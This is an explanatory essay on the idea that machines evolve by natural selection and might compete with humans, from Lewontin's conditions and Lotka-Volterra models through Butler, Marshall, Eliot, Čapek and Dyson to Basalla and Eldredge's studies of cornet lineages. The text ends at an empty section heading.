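# Machine evolution and the claim that technology can compete with humans and nature

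## What it would mean for machines to evolve and to compete

Machine evolution is the idea that machines, or technology as a whole, change by natural selection as living things do. A related idea is that machines could come to compete with people and other living things for energy, matter and space. Both are nearly as old as Darwin's theory. The English novelist Samuel Butler presented them to newspaper readers in 1863. They are separate claims that rest on different parts of biology, though people tend to argue for them together.

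### What natural selection requires

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the most widely cited statement of the first piece. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, and he later improved the wording. In plain terms the later version runs:

1. Variation. The members of a population differ from one another.
2. Heredity. Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members.
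3. Differences in reproduction. Some variants leave more offspring than others.

When all three hold for a trait, we can expect it to become more or less common over the generations. The 1970 wording required a little more: that offspring inherit fitness itself (how many offspring a variant leaves, compared with the average). In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains why that is too strict. If tall parents have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on.

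The list includes no genes, bodies or cells, and Lewontin himself concluded that anything in nature that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences may evolve. Whether a machine does these things depends on what one counts as the machine.

Electric kettles do not reproduce themselves, but people can copy a kettle, its design or the firm that makes it. A workshop that takes a mold from a rival's kettle and casts its own is copying the object, including any dent in the lid. More often, a factory works from drawings, and next year's drawings are this year's with a small change, such as a wider spout. The factory is copying a design, so a dent in one kettle is not passed on, but a change in the drawings appears in every kettle made afterwards. A firm also has its own suppliers, testing methods and policy on guarantees, and when two managers leave to found a company, they take these habits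 with them, which makes the firm the parent and the new company its offspring.

One of the three can succeed while another fails. A cheap kettle that breaks after a year may sell in enormous numbers and ruin its maker's reputation, which is success for the design and failure for the firm. Biology has the same kind of conflict. Lewontin reports that in one strain of the mold *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle crowds out the normal one inside the cell, but cells that carry only the mutant die. Selection among particles therefore favors the mutant, while selection among organisms works against it. Nobody can check the claim that "kettles evolve" without first specifying which unit is meant.

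Biologists call something a replicator if its structure is copied and its copies pass on their differences. A line of copies descending from one another is a lineage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes the replicator from the "interactor", which interacts with its environment as a single unit and so affects which replicators spread. With factory-made kettles, the design is the replicator and the kettle on the kitchen counter is the interactor. Godfrey-Smith points out that strict copying is not essential, since offspring only need to resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. This matters for technology because a new model is seldom an exact copy of the old one and often borrows from competitors' models too.

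### Change, choice, and selection without a chooser

In everyday speech, "evolution" covers any gradual change, much of which doesn't involve selection. When a phone company updates every handset it has sold, the whole population changes overnight, yet no variant has left more copies than another. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case closer to natural selection, in which a disease kills type B more often than type A before any individual has reproduced. The mix of types has changed, but he leans towards calling this a part of natural selection that is not sufficient alone.

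In human-controlled selection, people decide which variants leave copies. Dog breeding is the usual example. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine* that breeders have favored meekness and obedience in many breeds. Breeders kill aggressive animals or keep them from breeding.

In uncontrolled selection, variants spread through their own success, without anyone choosing them. Lewontin describes a very simple case in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) into a tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. When the tube also held a substance that slows copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. At those rates, and with enough building blocks, one mutant molecule would have about 1,400 times as many descendants as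 one original molecule after 41 minutes. People had prepared the tube, but they did not pick the winning molecule. Without the substance that slows copying, both kinds doubled in one minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when it was present.

Both the dogs and the RNA meet Lewontin's conditions, and Godfrey-Smith notes that biology has no theoretical use for a sharp distinction between natural and artificial selection. Forecasts about machines do need the distinction, because the conditions don't specify why one variant leaves more copies than another, and Boudry and Friederich argue that the reason determines which traits build up. A dog that bites won't be bred in a kennel, but biting may well help it leave descendants in a wild pack.

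Markets are a difficult case because people do all of the selecting, yet the overall result may be something none of them wanted. Each buyer deliberately chooses a kettle, for example, without choosing what kettles in general will be like in thirty years.

### Niches and competition

Selection does not require that anything be in short supply. Lewontin gives the example of two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, so there is selection even though the strains are not competing for food. Two populations can also compete for the same food for a long time without either of them evolving. So a proof that machines evolve would not show that they compete with anybody, and a data center and a farm can compete for water whether or not data centers evolve.

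A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions on which it lives. Two populations compete when both need a resource in limited supply, so that each leaves less for the other. If their niches are the same, ecologists expect competitive exclusion, the loss of one population because another uses the same limiting resource more effectively. The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized this in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He asks the reader to imagine a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 percent interest and the other 2.01. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, from each in proportion to his balance. The second depositor always ends up with everything, but the process is slow. With yearly interest and equal initial deposits, he needs about 70,000 years to become a thousand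 times richer than the first.

Real populations rarely have identical niches, and for partial overlap the standard tool is a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − (N1 + a12 N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − (N2 + a21 N1)/K2)

- N1 and N2 are the sizes of the two populations, and dN1/dt is the speed at which the first is changing at a given moment.
- r1 is the growth rate of population 1, per member, when there is no crowding.
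- K1 is its carrying capacity, the size at which it levels off when it has the place to itself.
- a12 is the effect of one member of population 2 on population 1. If a12 is 0.6, each member of population 2 uses up as much of population 1's room as 0.6 of its own members would. a21 is the same thing in the other direction.

The bracket is the share of room still free. When it is positive the population grows, and when it is negative the population shrinks.

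Let both carrying capacities be 1000, with a12 = 1.2 and a21 = 0.6. Suppose population 1 is at 1000 when a few members of population 2 arrive. The newcomers' bracket is 1 − (0.6 × 1000)/1000 = 0.4, so they multiply at 40 percent of their full rate. If population 2 is at 1000 instead and a few members of population 1 arrive, the bracket is 1 − (1.2 × 1000)/1000 = −0.2, and the newcomers die out. Population 2 therefore excludes population 1, and the populations end at 1000 and 0 respectively.

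If both coefficients are 0.6, each population can grow from a handful while the other is at its full size. LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation* gives this as the correct test for coexistence. The populations stop changing when N + 0.6N = 1000, so each settles at 625. Their total of 1250 is more than either could reach alone, but each is over a third smaller than it would be without the other.

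Coefficients below 1 don't guarantee survival either. If both stay at 0.6 but K2 rises to 2000, a few members of population 1 facing 2000 rivals have a bracket of 1 − 1200/1000 = −0.2, and they die out. Rivals that each have only a weak effect can still exclude a population if there are enough of them. If both coefficients are 1.2 and both carrying capacities are 1000, neither population can enter once the other is established, so whichever has the head start may keep the other out.

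The growth rates r1 and r2 played no part in these calculations. The textbook chapter *Direct competition and mutualism* makes the general point that with two species, the equilibrium sizes do not depend on r at all. In Hardin's bank, a slightly higher interest rate decides the outcome because deposits keep growing at the full rate forever. In the equations, crowding slows growth to zero, so what counts is growth under crowded conditions. Simha et al. (2022) give a version of this that ecologists call the R* rule, due to David Tilman, which says that when several species compete for one resource, the one that can persist on the lowest level of it wins. How little electricity each side can get by on is therefore a much better guide to who would win a contest for it than the fact that software can copy itself in seconds.

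The exclusion principle also has limits as evidence. Hardin concedes that nobody can test it alone, because when two similar species live side by side, ecologists look for a difference between their niches. Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade; one always died out, but not always the same one. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a model in which any number of species live on four resources. They showed that earlier proofs to the contrary had all assumed that growth rates respond linearly to resources. Anyone who uses the principle to argue that machines will end humanity therefore has to show how far the niches of humans and machines overlap.

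### When the other population helps

The coefficient a12 can also be negative. If both coefficients are −0.5, each member of one population adds room for the other, and both populations settle at 2000, where N − 0.5N = 1000. This is mutualism, in which each population raises the other's growth. The model becomes unrealistic if this effect is too strong. With both coefficients at −1.2, the term in brackets gets larger as the populations grow, so they increase without limit, which no real population does.

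Mixed signs give a third relation. If a12 is 0.5 and a21 is −0.5, population 2 harms population 1 and benefits from it. Population 1 ends at 400 and population 2 at 1200. Parasitism and predation both have this pattern.

Present-day machines fit none of these cases neatly, because they need humans to copy them. In the competition equations, removing population 2 always benefits population 1, which then grows to K1. But if population 1 is cars or servers and population 2 is people, removing the people leaves nobody to mine copper, staff factories or order replacements. The machines then wear out, and their number falls to zero.

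Biologists call a dependence like this obligate. Modelers usually represent it by making r negative, so that the population shrinks without its partner, but according to *Direct competition and mutualism*, the simple model then becomes unstable and one species is lost. A serious model of humans and machines therefore needs a different form.

Dependence also gives people only limited protection from machines. A tapeworm harms the host it needs. Holland and DeAngelis (2010), in *A consumer-resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, found that at some population densities a mutualism can change so that one partner overexploits the other and drives it extinct. Machines that need some people do not necessarily need eight billion. Their need for people does not protect anything else, either. Tractors cannot reproduce without factory workers, but they still displaced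 the draft horse. The protection lasts only as long as machines need people. If machines could reproduce autonomously, meaning without human decisions, labor or permission, they could become ordinary competitors.

Three questions, then, sort any claim that machines evolve and compete.

1. What is copied? It may be an object, a design, a program or a firm, and if nothing passes on its differences there is no natural selection to discuss.
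2. Who selects? People may choose the variants one by one, or choose only in the aggregate as buyers do, or not choose at all.
3. What is scarce? There has to be some resource that both sides need and that runs short, and it matters whether the machines could still get it, and still make copies, with the people gone.

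## Samuel Butler's argument and its first readers

Within a year of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin's American friend Asa Gray, a botanist, applied the theory to boats. In his review *Darwin on the Origin of Species* (*Atlantic Monthly*, July 1860), Gray compares variation to a man fitting a new rig or rudder to an old boat. If boats could have young, they would pass such changes on, as cattle do. In what Gray calls natural selection, old boats wear out or sink, people pick the best sorts for each use and improve them further, and in time the first boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between drop out of use.

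Strictly, Gray's example describes human-controlled selection, since people do the choosing, and the heredity is only hypothetical. His boats also compete only with other boats. Still, the computer scientists Taylor and Dorin start from the same decade when they trace the early history of these ideas in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018). In their chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, they call Gray's passage perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the evolution of technology.

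Gray used the example of boats to leave room for divine creation alongside Darwin's process. When steam power arrived, he pointed out, builders could have put an engine into an old hull, but they did better to design a new vessel. He compared this to the separate creation of a species.

Three years later Samuel Butler drew the opposite lesson from a steamship. Butler (1835–1902) was a Cambridge graduate who had declined to become a clergyman like his father and was raising sheep in New Zealand. He had read Darwin soon after he arrived, and in December 1862 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his dialogue defending the theory. Darwin saw a copy and recommended it to an editor. On 13 June 1863 *The Press* printed a letter by Butler, signed "Cellarius".

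### The letter of 1863

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, traces a single line of development from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day. In modern words, his argument runs:

1. Machines have developed much faster than plants and animals.
2. They descend from one another, and usefulness to people does the sorting among them that natural selection does among living things.
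3. People keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and this will one day do for machines what intellect has done for people.
4. Machines will therefore surpass people in power and also in self-control.
5. People will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines will treat them kindly, because they will need people to feed, repair and breed them.
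6. More people spend their lives tending machines every day, so machine supremacy is only a matter of time.

Butler concludes that people should destroy every machine at once. He adds that anyone who objects that this is impossible proves that people are already slaves to machines.

The first step of Butler's argument, that machines were improving quickly, was true enough in 1863, but his own explanation of it weakens the rest. In a footnote he contrasts the "more prompt action of the human selection" with the slower work of nature. If machines improve quickly because people are attending to them, their rapid improvement is no evidence of what they would do if people stopped.

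Butler has surprisingly good evidence for the second step. When a friend who had read the manuscript asked him for an example of a rudimentary organ in a machine, meaning a useless part left over from an ancestor, Butler pointed to the little knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. On very early pipes the knob was broad and flat, so that the pipe could rest on a table without the hot bowl marking the wood. It had since shrunk until it was no good for this, yet pipe makers still included it. Someone designing a pipe from scratch would have no reason to do so. The makers were evidently copying earlier pipes, including their useless parts, and this is the kind of heredity that selection needs. Butler's suggestion that watches might drive clocks to extinction has held up less well. Clocks have survived, presumably because wall clocks and wristwatches do different jobs.

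If machines leave copies because they serve people, as the second step assumes, selection should make them better servants, much as breeders have made many dogs meek. Butler doesn't explain how a process that rewards service would make machines the masters of people.

Butler's third step is close to a bare assertion. A steam engine that regulates its own speed is "self-acting" in his sense, but it is unclear why more self-regulation would amount to intellect. The later history of computing has made this guess look more plausible, and Taylor and Dorin note that Alan Turing referred to Butler in 1951 when he discussed machines more intelligent than people. In the fourth step, Butler adds that the machines will have no ambition, jealousy or unmet wants. Such machines might be admirable, but it is hard to see why they would want to rule anyone.

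Whether any of this would be bad for people depends on the fifth step. Butler asks the reader to imagine that every animal in Great Britain except man died, and that foreign trade stopped at the same time. A great many people would die too. He argues that machines would be as badly off, or worse, if mankind came to an end.

Butler's argument that machines would gain nothing from human extinction is reasonable, but it is a much weaker argument that they would be kind. He compares people to livestock and maintains that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. Even if he is right, a farmer's need for mutton protects the flock but does very little for the individual sheep. Butler answers, correctly, that machines cannot eat people, but his letter has people working for them as slaves.

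The kindness also has to end if the dependence ends, and here Butler contradicts himself. He first writes that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands". A few sentences later he grants that machines may develop reproductive organs after all, because people would like them to. The fifth step needs the first of these statements. (A recent population model of humans and AI puts the kindness claim into equations.)

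As a sheep farmer, Butler was well placed to see the flaw in the sixth step. A Canterbury shepherd may spend his whole working life feeding sheep, doctoring them and helping at lambing, but he is still in control, because he decides which of them breed and when to sell the flock. The hours spent tending something measure only how much labour it requires. Those hours are also the only thing people give up to the machines in the letter, since Butler never names a food, fuel or territory for which the two sides compete.

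Butler could show that machines are supreme only with a case in which people wanted to stop tending them and could not. He tries to supply one in his closing dilemma. But being unable to live without machines is dependence, and by his own fifth step machines depend on people too, so the dependence is no more reason to call people the slaves of machines than the reverse.

### Machines as limbs

Butler returned to England in 1864 and from there sent *The Press* an article that contradicts the letter. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "tipsy night thoughts") appeared on 29 July 1865, and R. A. Streatfeild later reprinted it in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of Butler's New Zealand writings. In it Butler calls it a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper" (Butler himself), who had treated machines as separate beings and expected them to triumph over mankind.

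Butler now argues that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. He supposes that our ape-like ancestors first carried sticks to lean on, came to walk upright over millions of years of leaning on them, and then discovered that a stick could also be a weapon and a lever. In his account, the modern Englishman keeps part of his memory in a pocket-book and grows an umbrella when it rains, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Butler writes that natural selection preserved these new limbs, that they "descended with modifications", and that this explains the difference between us and our ancestors.

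On this view, any competition is between well-equipped and badly equipped people. Butler concludes, though he admits the point is debatable, that the main varieties of mankind are the rich and the poor, because only a rich man can attach part of a steamship to himself. Some of his supporting evidence is worthless. For example, he asserts that Chinese civilization had become as fixed as that of ants because the Chinese had failed to invent new limbs.

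The limb view corrects a fault in the letter, where Butler counts nearly every gain in the power of machines as a human loss. A spade, for example, makes the digger stronger. But an ordinary limb has no descendants of its own and cannot thrive apart from the body, whereas a machine can spread while harming people. Cigarette-making machines spread through the world's factories while their product shortened customers' lives. In such cases it makes sense to trace the machine's line of descent separately from its owner's, even if in other cases the two prosper or decline together. The limb view nevertheless lasted, and the physicist J. D. Bernal took it much further in 1929.

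Butler seems to have changed his mind in 1865 and then changed it back almost at once. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of *Erewhon*, he recalled enlarging the 1863 letter for a London paper, the *Reasoner*, which published it on 1 July 1865 as "The Mechanical Creation". *Babbage Meets Darwin* adds that he wrote this piece after "Lucubratio Ebria", although it was published four weeks earlier. The two pieces, which put forward opposite theories, therefore appeared in London and Christchurch in the same month.

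### "The Book of the Machines"

Butler used both theories in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveler in a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. Three chapters present the treatise that persuaded them to do it. There Butler addresses the most obvious objection to the letter's argument, that machines cannot reproduce.

In *Erewhon*, Butler replies that very few living things reproduce without help either. Flowers need bees to carry their pollen, yet nobody concludes that flowers have no reproductive system. Most ants in a colony gather and store food and leave breeding to others. Butler therefore sees no need for a steam engine to give birth to a little steam engine, since other machines already make nearly all machines. He expects each class of machine to have its own "mechanical breeders", and each advanced machine to have many parents. He thinks a complicated machine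 is really "a city or society", and that people are wrong to regard it as a single thing.

This refutes the objection as it stands. A flower that cannot breed without bees still passes on its own color and shape, so natural selection can still act on things that need help to reproduce. But Butler goes on to write that machines can produce machines of any class, however different from themselves, and he seems not to notice how much this concedes. A sewing machine does not inherit the features of the lathe that turned its parts. Like factory-made kettles, machines get their inherited features from drawings rather than from the machines that make them.

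An ant colony is a better comparison for machine reproduction than bees pollinating flowers. Worker ants differ from the queen that laid them, but her eggs carry what is needed to make both workers and queens. Drawings likewise carry what is needed to make different kinds of machine. In 1872, however, people made the drawings and chose which ones to build. This gave them more control over machines than bees have over flowers, since bees influence which flowers set seed but don't redesign them.

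The treatise also addresses the letter's other weak point, how machines go from servants to masters. According to Butler's Erewhonian author, machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Each inventor or manufacturer expects to gain by improving machines, and so spends enormous labor on making them "breed better and better". Selection then favors whatever people will pay for, which may differ greatly from what is good for them. Taylor and Dorin describe this as humans and machines evolving together, driven by the market.

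The harm Butler had in mind was partly biological. Machines might "so equalise men's powers" that a weak man would do as well as a strong one. Natural selection would stop weeding out physical weakness, and over the generations the human body could become rudimentary, like the knob on the pipe.

This is a far better argument than the letter's, because it doesn't require machines to have ambition or roles to reverse suddenly. It describes parasitism, but it is still incomplete. Pleasing customers while harming them is much less than governing them, and customers who notice the harm can stop buying, which is more or less what the Erewhonians do, by force.

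A second Erewhonian writer defends the machines before they are destroyed, using the arguments of "Lucubratio Ebria". He says that man is a "machinate mammal", an animal that makes some of its own limbs, and that destroying the machines would mean cutting those limbs off. He loses the argument, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a limit they agree on after long wrangling over whether to spare a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen. Butler never reconciles the two treatises, but a reader can accept parts of both, because a machine can be a limb to its owner and also belong to a line of machines that does well at people's expense.

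### Was Butler joking?

Several reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as an attempt to discredit Darwin's theory by showing that it led to absurd conclusions, such as pregnant steam engines.

Butler denied this in the *Preface to Second Edition*, which appeared the same year. He wrote that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin, for whom he had "the most profound admiration", and he blamed himself for leaving the chapters unexplained. He was surprised that no reviewer had thought of the book that was the most natural target for "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy", but he declined to name it. The usual candidate is *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Bishop Joseph Butler, who defended Christianity by drawing parallels with nature.

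If the preface is sincere, the chapters parody a way of arguing, and Butler himself regarded the case for machine supremacy as specious. This makes trouble for Taylor and Dorin, who treat the Erewhonian's words as a fair guide to Butler's own thinking on the ground that the chapters grew out of his earlier articles. On the other hand, it would be odd to spend the best part of ten years rewriting a joke about a bishop. In the later preface he recalls that the limb view led him to the theory of *Life and Habit*, a book of 1877, and he still believed that theory to be "quite sound". My best guess would be

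 that he meant the limbs more seriously than the masters.

Butler's admiration for Darwin did not last. In *Evolution, Old and New* he set out to show how much Darwin owed to earlier evolutionists, including Darwin's grandfather. Scholars still disagree about whether the machine writings support Darwin's theory or criticize it. E. M. Forster, who admired Butler, called him "a master of the oblique" and thought the confusion was part of his technique.

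### Marshall's machine

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, a young Cambridge mathematician who later helped found neoclassical economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to the Grote Club, a small discussion society at the university. The paper described evolving machines more exactly than Butler ever did, and without irony. Marshall wanted to know how much of the mind's activity mechanical causes could explain.

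*Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes Marshall's design at length. The machine senses and acts on its surroundings, and its brain is a large collection of wheels. Whenever two wheels turn together, the machine links them with a light band. Each repetition tightens the band, until turning one wheel also turns the other. The machine thus learns by association. Marshall then explains how it could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions.

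Marshall then supposes that the machine, "like Paley's watch, might make others like itself". The theologian William Paley had argued in 1802 that living bodies imply a divine designer just as a watch implies a watchmaker. Taylor and Dorin cover this argument in another chapter, *Animals and Machines*. Marshall instead uses the watch to describe natural selection. The machine's descendants would differ slightly from their parents by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would get fuel most easily and have the best chance of staying active for a long time. Natural selection, which he observes involves "only purely mechanical agencies", would be in full operation.

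Marshall's account includes nearly everything that Lewontin would require a century later. The copies vary, and they resemble their parents. Marshall leaves unstated only that a machine that stays active longer must also make more copies if its kind is to spread. The selection is uncontrolled, and some machines obtain fuel more easily than others. He thought that the same process could enable machines to cooperate and communicate, and even give them strong sympathy and moral character. He also imagined a very powerful machine that discovers laws unknown to us and digs for its own coal where nobody had heard of any.

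A machine that finds its own fuel and builds other machines like itself does not need people, which undercuts Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly. Marshall did not pursue this because he was modeling the mind, not making a forecast. He also assumed the hard part, which is that the machine could reproduce. His paper specifies how the machine learns but not how it would build another.

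Hardly anyone could follow up the idea, because Marshall's paper stayed unpublished until 1994, when the historian Tiziano Raffaelli edited it. In *Marshall's Early Philosophical Notebook*, Raffaelli quotes Marshall recalling that philosophy, unlike economics, used to get him out of bed at five in the morning.

### Eliot's unconscious successors

George Eliot reached a large public with a bleaker version of the argument in her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). In a short chapter called "Shadows of the Coming Race", the narrator argues with an optimistic friend named Trost. The narrator expects machines to acquire "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction" and to take over unskilled work first, then the most intellectual kinds. Human bodies would grow feeble from disuse, and mankind would eventually die out.

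Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" all this from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin are unconvinced. Eliot had read Darwin within days of publication, knew him personally, and lived with George Henry Lewes, who was writing about whether animals are machines, so she could have arrived at the idea independently. They also think it possible, and perhaps likely, that she was deliberately alluding to *Erewhon*. Her title refers to *The Coming Race*, a novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton, and when *Erewhon* was first published anonymously, many people took it for a sequel to that novel.

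Whatever Eliot borrowed from Butler, she made an important change by removing the machines' consciousness. Butler's letter gives them minds in "perpetual calm". Eliot's machines carry out changes as delicate as those of human language but feel nothing, and when people are gone there is "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

The argument of Eliot's narrator depends on what consciousness does. If it helps its owner to act well, an unconscious machine would be at a disadvantage. If it merely accompanies the work, selection cannot favor it, because selection acts on what a machine does, and a machine without feelings could do the same things with fewer resources. No one in 1879 could settle which is true. The possibility of unconscious successors still matters, because Butler half invites readers of his letter to console themselves that wiser and happier beings will replace them,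 and that consolation disappears if the successors experience nothing.

### From the stage to George Dyson

In the twentieth century the idea passed mainly into fiction. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground rooms where a single global Machine supplies everything they need. Their bodies have degenerated, as Butler and Eliot feared. When the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down, the Machine fails and civilization collapses with it. Forster reverses Butler's case of the British animals, because people die when the Machine fails, not because it defeats them.

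Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, is more useful for thinking about reproduction. Its robots are biochemical workers, mass-produced in a factory where robots do most of the work. But they cannot make their own living material, because the formula for it is in a safe. When they rebel and surround the building, the people inside realize that the formula is all they have to bargain with, since the robots will wear out and die off without it.

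Čapek saw that machines could do nearly all the work of making machines and still be unable to reproduce if someone else held the instructions. Taylor and Dorin compare those instructions, the secret formula in his play, to the robots' DNA. They find that only Čapek, among the early writers they survey, seriously considered people controlling how robots reproduce. Most of the others assumed that machines would take over no matter what people did. The play also suggests that this kind of control lasts only as long as the formula stays secret.

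John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) is friendlier to the machines. They live in partnership with people until invaders arrive from another solar system. To fight the invaders, the machines design a more intelligent machine, which leads to a series of better ones. The last of these drives the invaders off, but by then no people are left. Despite its title, the story contains very little natural selection. Each machine is deliberately designed, as Gray's steamship was, rather than arising from a population of variants that leave different numbers of copies. Campbell's characters value this kind of change for its speed, since machines advance greatly overnight while flesh needs thousands of years for a single step.

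In 1997, the historian of technology George Dyson reused Butler's title for *Darwin Among the Machines*, a book about the growth of computers and the networks that connect them. Dyson took seriously what Butler may have meant as a parody. Butler's 1863 letter used animals mainly as a comparison, to show people what their own future might be like, but Dyson describes nature as a third player in a game with human beings and machines. He says he is on nature's side, but he suspects that nature is on the side of the machines.

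## Whether ordinary technology evolves, and whether anyone steers it

Butler's best evidence that machines inherit features from one another was the useless knob under the bowl of his pipe. The American historian George Basalla collected many more such cases in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He argued against the belief that inventions have no ancestors and appear when a genius thinks of them or people badly need them. Dix's *books* (2012), a blog post comparing theories of invention, breaks Basalla's theory into four parts: artifacts come in enormous variety; new ones are small variations on old ones; people introduce the variations for many reasons, including play; and selection then removes the less useful ones.

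### Continuity and combination

Basalla argues for continuity using inventions that look sudden. He traces Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 to the *charka*, an Indian device whose two rollers pinch the seeds out of cotton. Rollers worked badly on the cotton grown inland in the American South because its seeds cling, so Whitney used wire teeth. Inventors of barbed wire imitated the thorny hedges that farmers already planted. Joseph Henry's electric motor of 1831 had a rocking beam, like a steam engine.

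This is good evidence of heredity but not yet of selection, because one engineer improving one machine for forty years would leave the same kind of series. Selection needs rival variants, which are easy to find. In 1900 American manufacturers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars, and gasoline cars later displaced the other two. Buyers did the selecting, and Kara.Reviews' *The Evolution of Technology* notes that Basalla carefully separates this from natural selection. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, asks whether theories like Basalla's are truly evolutionary, but the cars do meet Lewontin's conditions.

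In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur explains new technologies as combinations of old ones. A jet engine combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, all of which engineers already had in some form. Small variations alone don't explain it, he argues, because nobody could reach a jet engine by making small changes to a piston engine. Once the jet engine exists, it can become a part of something else, so the stock of technologies grows from what is already in it.

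In 2006 Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tried this out with a program that wired simple logic circuits together at random and kept those that at least partly met a need on a list the two had written. Starting from one elementary gate, the program produced circuits that add binary numbers, but only when the list also included simpler needs as stepping stones.

### The family tree of the cornet

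Niles Eldredge was well placed to test the comparison with species. He is a paleontologist who studies trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals, and he owns about 500 cornets, which are compact relatives of the trumpet. *Material Cultural Evolution*, a 2004 interview by Barnet and Eldredge, describes how he chose 36 of the cornets, recorded 17 features of each (such as the position of the bell) and analyzed the data with the program he used for his trilobites.

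Such a program relies on features forming groups within groups. All mammals have hair but only some have a placenta, so hair presumably came first, and the placental mammals form a smaller branch inside the larger one. The cornets' features did not form groups this way, and Eldredge's diagram had flat lines from which many instruments arose at once, instead of the forking branches of a species tree.

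The cause was copying between makers. Around 1855 the Parisian maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. By the 1860s makers were doing the same to cheap cornets that still had an older type of valve. The improvement had spread from a newer branch to an older one that had already separated. Eldredge (2009), in *Material Cultural Macroevolution*, compares this to a new feature of dogs spreading to cats. He found the 17 features almost entirely "unlinked", meaning that makers could mix them freely, so you can infer little about an instrument's bell from its valves.

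Ilya Tëmkin, a biologist, and Eldredge published the full study in *Current Anthropology* in 2007, now with 39 cornets. According to *Cornets* (2013), which quotes their method, they analyzed the same data in three ways:

1. Neighbor-joining, which starts from a table of how much each instrument differs from every other and builds a tree by joining close ones step by step.
2. Maximum parsimony, which searches for the tree that needs the fewest changes of features.
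3. A network program, which uses the table of differences and adds cross-links between branches.

Tëmkin and Eldredge then drew the cross-links onto the first tree. They kept only the links supported by at least one feature in one of the shortest parsimony trees.

*Cornets* includes the complaint that probably nobody else could repeat this procedure. Eldredge calls the raw output of tree-building programs on such data "almost invariably gibberish", and says that he tempered it with patents, advertisements and the known order of inventions. The finished diagram is therefore partly a summary of documents and should not be treated as an independent discovery about cornets. The evidence of borrowing does not depend on the diagram, because the documents record the borrowing directly. The ordinary trees also failed, as we would expect if there was borrowing.

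Trees work better on simpler artifacts. Tëmkin and Eldredge also studied the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, and its tree largely followed its makers' language groups. Veloz, Tëmkin and Gabora reanalyzed 15 psalteries in *A Conceptual Network-Based Approach to Inferring the Cultural Evolutionary History of the Baltic Psaltery* (2012), linking each to the ones most similar to it. When they compared only physical features, the instruments again grouped mostly by language. When they compared only sacred symbolism, the Baltic instruments were linked to the Slavic ones instead of the Estonian ones. Veloz and colleagues suggest that masters taught construction to apprentices who spoke their language, while decoration passed between neighbors.

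Their data included 80 physical features and 20 symbolic ones. When they gave the symbolic features three quarters of the weight, the two oldest instruments, from medieval Novgorod, moved from the Baltic group to the Finnic one. They think this fits the archaeology better, because many Finns lived in Novgorod. However, the inferred ancestry depends on weights that researchers have to choose.

### What is left of the comparison with species

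Borrowing does not stop technology from evolving. Bacteria also pass genes to distant relatives, and they still evolve. Gray, Greenhill and Ross, who defend using tree methods on culture, point out that biological evolution is often far from tree-like too. Cornet designs evolve because they vary, they resemble earlier designs, and some are copied much more than others.

Borrowing undermines the idea of a lineage. A cornet model is not a line of descent like a species, because its valves and its bell may have different ancestors. Parts are better candidates for replicators than whole models. So a forecaster who describes one "species" of machine driving out another has to explain why the winner's advantage would not simply be copied into the loser.

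A second difference, according to Eldredge, is that mutations happen without regard to what an organism needs, whereas makers devise new designs for a purpose. In the late 1830s François Périnet invented a valve in which the air passed across the piston and avoided the sharp turns of the older Stölzel valve. His valve was an alternative to the older one and did not descend from it. In his interview with Barnet, Eldredge concludes that variation and selection are fused in designed things, because a designer imagines and selects a variant in the same act.

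His own cornets suggest that this is too strong. Between about 1900 and the First World War, American makers brought out a great many new designs, most of which soon disappeared. Each maker had chosen his design on purpose but couldn't know whether it would sell, and the market then selected among the designs.

Better instruments do not always outsell worse ones, either. Eldredge (2002) reports that many makers sold their own versions of the leading Courtois and Besson cornets, sometimes under those names. The Courtois model dominated for nearly half a century, then nearly disappeared around 1900. Eldredge found no war, slump or technical advance that explained this, and his best explanation is that the new century made people want something that looked modern. In his view, a surprisingly large share of the details of cornet history had nothing to do with how well the instruments played.

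### Ellul and the growth of technique

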